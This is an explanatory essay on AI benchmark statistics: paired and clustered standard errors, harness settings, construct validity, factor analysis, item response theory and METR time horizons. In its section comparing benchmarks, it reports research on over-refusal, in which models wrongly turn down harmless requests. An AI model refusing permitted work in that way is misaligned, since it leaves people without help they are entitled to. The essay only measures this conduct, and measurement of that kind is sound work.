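The standard error is 1.8 points for A and 1.9 for B. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of 1.8² + 1.9², or about 2.6 points. By convention, researchers consider a gap statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. A 4-point lead is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance.

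But both models answered the same questions, and this makes a more precise comparison possible. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

The 460 questions on which the models agree reveal nothing about which is better. They disagree on 40, and A wins 30 of those. To get the paired standard error, give each question a difference of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 0.04, and its standard error is

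√((40/500 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 0.0125

or 1.25 points. The lead is now more than three times its standard error. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses produce a split as lopsided as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 tries.

The standard error of the lead depends on how many questions the models disagree on. If they had disagreed on 120 questions and A had been right on 70 of them, the lead would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be about 2.2 points and luck would again be a plausible explanation.

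Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no further testing. Pairing does require each model's result on every question, which is another reason for the releases proposed in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. These releases would also record the test conditions. Miller suggests that developers could more simply publish the correlation between two models' results, from which anyone can calculate the paired standard error.

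Many benchmarks are too small to detect the leads that companies advertise. In Miller's worked example, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five, even when the models are compared question by question and there is no randomness in their answers. Agent benchmarks can miss even larger differences. Liu and Han calculate that with their 45 hard tasks, a 13-point difference between two harnesses would show up clearly only about half the time.

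### Related questions and repeated runs

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that results on different questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for the correlation between results within a group, such as the questions about one passage. The usual formula still holds if those results are uncorrelated, but if they always match, each group counts as a single question.

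For an Anthropic model on DROP, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, while the clustered standard error, which accounts for related questions, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. The full set of questions therefore gave a score about as precise as 1,000 unrelated questions would have. On a multilingual mathematics test that repeats the same 250 problems in several languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one. Bug reports from the same software project could also be related.

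Scores also vary by chance because a model's answers can change from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A developer that published only its best run would gain a few points from luck.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Tiny rounding differences can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a phrase. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched more widely and succeeded.

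Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because doing so changes the model being tested. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at a temperature of 0 in a simple harness.

Repeating the test and averaging the results works better, but it removes only part of the error. DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.1 points by the formula. Its scores across the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the total variance (the square of the standard error). Averaging unlimited runs would remove that half and lower the standard error to about 1.5 points. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it.

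Many repeated runs are enough to compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A single run can be misleading, as Liu and Han found when they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in three harnesses on the larger task set. In the first run, the harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one trailed another by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference on a standard test. The difference was no longer significant when the two runs were combined.

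### Equal settings or best settings

Repeating a test does not correct for a difference in settings, because the difference favours the same model in every run. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to give them the same version of the questions, grader, tools, internet access, computer resources, token budget and number of attempts, and handle connection errors the same way for both. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks until the settings are known to match.

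Testing two models with the same settings shows which does better under those settings, but they may suit one model more than the other. In OpenCode, for example, Qwen3.8-27B would be at a disadvantage against a model that writes shorter responses. Models with the same limit on one resource can also use different amounts of another. Under the same eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

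Evaluators can instead give each model the settings that suit it best, which shows what each can achieve when someone makes an effort. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much AI can do. Adapting the harness to each model risks fitting the harness to the test. *Harness-Bench* (2026) guards against this by choosing each model's harness on one group of tasks and scoring it on another. Zhang and colleagues would also accept running every model in every harness and publishing all the results, which is the most informative and most expensive option.

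A company choosing between two models for its own software should test both in the set-up it will use. When judging how dangerous a model is, its performance under the best settings matters more, because an attacker can choose the harness and pay for more tokens. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token limit and simple harness understate what models can do, but keeps them for tracking progress because they make time horizons measurable and comparable. It also runs some tests with far higher token limits. One is a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

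## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark score may measure something other than the ability in the benchmark's name, even after an evaluator has corrected the answer key, matched the settings and averaged enough runs to make the score precise. A test of "reasoning" might mostly measure memory, and a test of "bias" might mostly measure careful reading. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and personality tests, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their methods, as well as the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

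### What construct validity means

A test used only to predict an outcome doesn't have to measure a particular ability. An employer who hires people by how well they handle blocks can check the test by seeing whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. Nobody can check a test of anxiety this way, because there is no independent record of how anxious each person really is.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called an attribute like anxiety a *construct*. Psychologists cannot observe it directly, but they suppose that people have it and expect it to affect their test results. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting test scores as a measure of that attribute.

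Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Anxiety would explain that pattern much better than ambition would.

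Cronbach and Meehl called the expected relationships around a construct its *nomological network*. Test results support the claim that a test measures the construct it is named after when they fit this network, including where the theory predicts no relationship. This support is always a matter of degree, and later results can weaken it.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) showed how a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other abilities. The parts of a social intelligence test from the 1930s correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, and slightly better with parts of a test of general mental alertness. The test therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

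They also warned that every score depends partly on the method of measurement. In one set of data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

For AI benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general idea into a formula:

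M(F) ∧ A → I

Conclusions drawn from models' benchmark scores depend on assumptions as well as the scores themselves. For example, a model might pick the right letter on 88% of a set of medical exam questions. To conclude that it knows medicine as well as a doctor does, one has to assume that the questions cover what doctors know and that picking the right letter requires knowing it. Repeating the test more carefully makes the score more accurate but provides no support for these assumptions.

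### Four kinds of evidence

*Content* evidence is about whether the questions cover the ability. Many developers quote scores on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on the AIME and still fail on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

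*Convergent* evidence comes from agreement between tests of the same ability, and it is stronger when the tests work differently. One benchmark labelled as a test of reasoning uses multiple-choice logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. Another, GSM8K, uses arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren and requires a number as the answer. If both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. Agreement between near copies is much weaker evidence. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that reworked versions of common-sense benchmarks rank models much as the originals did, but this might happen even if neither version measures common sense.

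Tests of different abilities should correlate only weakly, and a benchmark has *discriminant* evidence when they do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for this evidence in twelve benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Four of them, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of tools over many steps. Scores on these four correlated almost as strongly with the academic tests as with each other, and the four still did not form a separate group after Zhu removed the effect of release date. A company choosing a model by its GDPval score therefore has little evidence that the score reflects an ability to do work that is separate from what the academic tests measure.

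*Predictive* evidence shows that scores forecast something else people care about. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* compared common-sense scores with performance on tasks that depend on understanding what people mean in context, controlling for the models' size, family and results on other tests. Two of the benchmarks, including one about false beliefs, predicted this performance fairly consistently, but common-sense scores overall predicted it unevenly. Reworked versions of the benchmarks predicted it little better than the originals.

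These kinds of evidence can conflict. Zhu's four work benchmarks did not form a distinct group, but scoring each model on several abilities predicted its results on them slightly better than a single overall score did. It also predicted results on the academic benchmarks better. Models therefore seem to differ in more than one way, but "academic" and "economic" may be the wrong names for the differences. With prediction methods that fitted the data less well, the single score predicted better.

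### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

Raji and colleagues think no amount of such evidence could justify a benchmark for something as broad as language understanding. They compare such a benchmark to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book, where Grover finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside, even though the museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world.

Part of their argument concerns what benchmark designers happened to include. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. All the remaining tasks involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. In ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Choosing tasks and images more carefully could fix these faults.

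The rest of the argument would apply however well the designers chose. A language's grammar is fairly self-contained, but understanding what people say also takes knowledge of the world, which has no boundary. Any dataset is finite and made by particular people at a particular time, and adding questions can't make it complete. Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broad abilities by other means, such as analysing a model's errors and searching for failures. They worry about claims like Microsoft's in January 2021 that beating the human score on GLUE's harder successor was "an important milestone toward general AI".

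*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as representative examples, used because testing everything is impossible. Cronbach and Meehl required a tester who relies on sampling to define the full range of possible questions and draw from it systematically. A tester can do this for the bug reports of a given set of software projects, but not for language understanding, because nobody has a list of everything it involves.

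Cronbach and Meehl also suggest a better reply, which needs no such list. They imagine a psychologist who finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge tests correlate, and who decides that intelligence is skill with words. This implies that scores on wordless tests, which nobody has run yet, should not correlate with the others. Then scores on a block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, turn out to correlate strongly with them, and the psychologist has to revise the idea. A few tests had supported a general claim, and another test refuted it. Finite evidence supports general claims in every science, provided that the claims imply predictions that could fail.

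Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers who test language models for reasoning should first write down what they mean by it and how it relates to other abilities, and only then build tests. Freiesleben would start from a standard theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism or planning several steps ahead, and is related to abilities such as working memory. No single benchmark could then establish that a model reasons well. That claim would rest on a pattern of results from many benchmarks, which is easier to collect from models than from people because a model can take hundreds of tests.

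The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds a stricter view, that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. Showing that a reasoning benchmark meets this standard would probably require finding the mechanisms of reasoning inside the language model. Researchers have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower abilities, such as addition. Freiesleben thinks it would be excessive to stop talking about model abilities until they find more, because ability terms are useful for describing and predicting what models do.

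Freiesleben's proposal answers the claim that a finite set of tests could never support a conclusion about a general ability. It doesn't justify such a conclusion from GLUE or ImageNet, because their designers did not choose the tasks according to any theory of the ability. Freiesleben also acknowledges that abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. And Raji and colleagues could fairly respond that correlations among benchmarks only show that the benchmarks resemble each other. To learn whether scores reflect what models do outside the benchmarks, somebody has to compare the two.

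### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and screened the results with help from a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then assessed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only datasets that happened to be available. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers, so in most cases a reader couldn't tell whether one model's lead might be due to chance.

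Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. The standard for evidence was low, since it could include the authors' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the review cannot show whether practice has improved since. A second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review's percentages are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest.

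Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite this review and conclude that the missing evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". That goes further than the review does, since a lack of evidence leaves a benchmark's validity unknown rather than disproving it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that the validity of many popular psychological measures is also unknown, because few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice.

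### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Using other benchmarks to check whether a benchmark's name fits what it measures requires running them all on the same models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models, ranging from tiny open models to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-flash. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities and 39 tested safety. The team gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning", "knowledge", "refusal" or "bias", based on what its designers said it measured or on an earlier classification.

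They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of these, the best models scored barely higher than the middle ones. On the other four, three of the models ranked differently than in an earlier large study, apparently because the grader gave credit for following a format. One of these four, bAbI, had a prompt that called for a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a route such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

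For the remaining 48, the team compared rankings, because a 70% on one benchmark may mean something quite different from a 70% on another. They used Spearman's correlation, which in its simplest form is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose two tests rank five models the same way, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models move by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. The team calculated ρ for each pair of benchmarks and compared the average for same-label pairs with the average for different-label pairs.

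**Reasoning and knowledge.** Capability benchmarks agreed well with each other. Summarization stood apart, but among the rest, two benchmarks with the same label agreed no better on average than two with different labels. A model that ranked high on knowledge tests generally ranked high on reasoning tests too. One shared ability also predicted results on individual questions about as well as separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge did.

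This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary would also produce similar rankings, because both increase with age. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this general ability. Their harness may have added to the overlap by allowing only five tokens for a multiple-choice response. A model that reasons in its visible answer had no room to do so, and under those conditions a reasoning test could easily behave like a knowledge test.

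Benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks that shared a label. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse on "bias" by choosing a different bias benchmark.

Two of the bias benchmarks show how this can happen. A question in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. DecodingTrust-Fair gives the model a person's race, sex, age and education, has it predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and penalises it if its predictions differ between groups. A model that reads more carefully and knows more about real income inequality could therefore rise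 in the BBQ ranking and fall in the other without becoming more or less prejudiced.

Low agreement is not always a fault. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be related. Safety concepts may also have several independent parts, so two good tests could disagree because they cover different parts. A reader would then learn little from a single score labelled "bias" unless the label also identified the part it covered.

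Refusal tests measure whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Over-refusal tests therefore detect a fault that refusal tests miss, as they were designed to. But a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, could still explain much of both scores.

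Refusals can also distort a score meant to measure something else. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions it received, and the grader counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The score would look much the same if the model had not known the answers.

Campbell and Fiske's warning about methods applied to benchmarks too. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and calculated how well a shared label and a shared scoring format each predicted that two tests would rank models similarly. Format was about twice as strong a predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for the label. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, tests scored by a judge model and all others, the label added no predictive power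 beyond format.

The second result is weaker than it looks because a judge model marked all but one of the refusal tests in the comparison and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a test's format from that of the concept it is meant to measure. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but it is only one benchmark.

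The bias tests provide better evidence. Several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias, the gender scores from two different tests should agree. Instead, a test's gender score correlated much more strongly with its own race score than with another test's gender score, by an average difference of 0.72. The schoolchildren's scores for courtesy and honesty showed the same pattern. Models could be prone to both kinds of bias together, but then the different tests should have agreed as well.

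**BBQ accuracy.** Desai and colleagues also asked whether some benchmarks would fit better under another label. Ignoring whether correlations were positive or negative, BBQ accuracy had an average correlation with reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because accuracy does not distinguish prejudice from careless reading. Either could lead a model to answer "John" to the question about Maria and John. BBQ also has a bias score, which developers report less often.

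The missing correction for general ability matters here too. Results on the bias tests hardly agree with one another, so almost any test on which better models do better will look more like a reasoning test than a bias test. The comparison shows that accuracy on BBQ depends heavily on how capable a model is, but not whether reasoning in particular is responsible. The method does not relabel every test, since OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, matched its own label much better than any capability label the team tried.

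These results do not come only from old, weak models. When the team split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, for OR-Bench, pointed the same way but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38, compared with 0.21 among the older ones.

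Developers still use BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release materials for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), and one of two in those for Claude Opus 4.6.

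## Combining many benchmarks into one number

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zhu cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, with all 66 pairs positively correlated. Because the scores are so closely correlated, one number can summarise most of a model's results. Several organisations publish such a number, but they calculate it in quite different ways.

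### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman saw the same pattern in people, and explained it by a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity that affects every score. *Factor analysis* is the method for estimating it. In the simplest version, a model's score on test *i* has two parts:

scoreᵢ = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

Here *g* is the model's level of the general factor, λᵢ (the test's *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. Suppose *g* and all the scores are on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the test-specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

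Researchers see only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. The square of the first test's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. With many tests, no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly, so software finds the closest fit. Researchers add more factors if one factor leaves too much of the correlations unexplained.

The number of factors researchers keep depends on the rule they choose. Zhu mentions one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor extracted from random numbers would. The first factor explained as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, while random numbers would rarely give more than 1.79. The second factor explained only as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, so Zhu kept only the first.

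### Size, training or ability

A general factor describes how models differ, but it doesn't explain why. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so *g* may reflect little more than size, just as the link between the children's shoe sizes and vocabularies reflected their age. Shared training could also produce a general factor. If developers prepare their models for the same popular kinds of task, a company with better training data will improve on many tests at once, even if the skills have nothing in common. Or the tests may all draw on a real common ability, such as following a long argument without losing track.

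Size is the easiest of these to check, at least for open models, because their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) is public. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Zhu's summary, ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and it tracked the parameter count. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from size alone, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the overlap, but the remaining correlation is still substantial.

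Kearns then proposed a *structured capabilities model*, which combines two earlier methods. Factor analysis allows for errors in the scores but ignores model size. *Observational scaling laws*, the computer scientists' alternative, reduce the scores to a few summary numbers and use them to predict performance on new tasks. This method doesn't allow for measurement error, so the summary numbers also reflect the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's version, an AI model's size influences its abilities, which determine its scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared under this approach, which fitted the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the scaling laws.

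The dominant factor disappears partly because Kearns's statistical model uses size to explain why scores rise together. If larger AI models do have more of some general ability, that ability will therefore appear as an effect of size.

The method also requires parameter counts, which the leading companies mostly keep secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Removing their effect lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. Newer models also have better data and training methods, so removing the effect of release date removes some real progress too. Zhu's advice that buyers compare models released at about the same time is still sound, because a leaderboard that mixes models from different months ranks them largely by something that tracks their age.

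The four benchmarks that imitate paid work failed Zhu's structural test, because they formed no factor of their own, but passed the predictive test. The results differed because the structural test required a much larger effect. With only 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting), a second factor had to explain more variation than 1.57 benchmarks to beat random numbers, and it explained only as much as 0.91 benchmarks. The predictive test required only a small, consistent gain. A single index explained 77.1% of the variation in held-out work scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. A gain of that size can be real but far too small to count as a separate factor.

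Even the predictive result doesn't show that work benchmarks contain information the academic ones lack. Zhu held back one benchmark at a time, so the forecast for GDPval could still use the other three work benchmarks. Zhu did not run the harder test of holding back all four.

### Item response theory

The leaderboard that Zhu used listed 548 configurations, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Gaps like these are normal, and averaging only the available scores would favour models tested on easy benchmarks.

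*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating how hard each question is along with how able each test-taker is. In its one-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73%, two units above gives 88%, and one unit below gives 27%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. This S-shaped curve is the *logistic function*, or σ for short.

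Software estimates both the abilities and the difficulties by searching for the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so researchers have to choose where zero is.

Models that took more than one test link the tests together. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the questions in a test are equally hard, and set the old test's difficulty to 0:

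| | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model Z | not taken | 73% | 3 |

Model Y scored 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at 2. It scored 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model Z scored 73% on the new test, which puts its ability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 3. Model X also scored 73%, but on the easier old test, which puts its ability at 1. Z is therefore two units better than X, even though they took no test in common, and would be expected to score about 95% on the old test.

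### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α accounts for how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Scores rise slowly as models improve if the questions range from trivial to very hard, but rise quickly within a narrow range of capability if the questions are all about equally hard.

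The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the tests. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, was at 1.60 and GPT-5 was at 2.65. The best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

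Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same method with newer data and a different numerical scale. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on it, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A single capability score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data don't show whether a test is hard or impossible, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. Many of the scores also came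 from outside sources that used different harnesses, which makes them harder to compare.

The order of models on such a scale is more reliable than the distances between them. A figure like "0.55 units a year" depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A capability of 2.65 means little to someone who hasn't used the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a computer can mark. One of the easiest is picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Repairing the input files for a molecular simulation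 takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. For tasks without usable times, researchers estimated how long a professional would take.

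Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. This is close to item response theory, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty comes from how long people took rather than from which models succeeded.

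For example, if a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7 (using base-2 logarithms, so that one unit is a doubling of task length), its predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 67% on 30-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

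METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long the model can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, and isn't even on each one. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

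In early 2025 the longest horizon was about 110 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been much faster since. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

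Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. Under their conversion formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year on the scale corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. This doesn't independently confirm METR's trend, because they fitted the formula to METR's horizons.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

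Before the November update, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in May 2026. When a model solves nearly every task, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and METR has to extend the curve to find it. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

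Cotra, who works at METR, adds that estimates of how long people take are more often guesses when the tasks are long. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. This addresses the shortage of very long tasks but may increase the reliance on guesses.

Changing the tasks can change the results even when the models stay the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

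Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if all the timings were off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts where people failed, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a potentially serious bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

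Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

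Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into the time humans take. After simple rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The chart is therefore good evidence that models have become steadily better at this kind of task. The conversion into minutes and hours is less certain. It may not hold for tasks that take weeks, and it may not work at all in other fields. On video-understanding tasks, METR found that the time humans take was only weakly related to whether a model succeeded.

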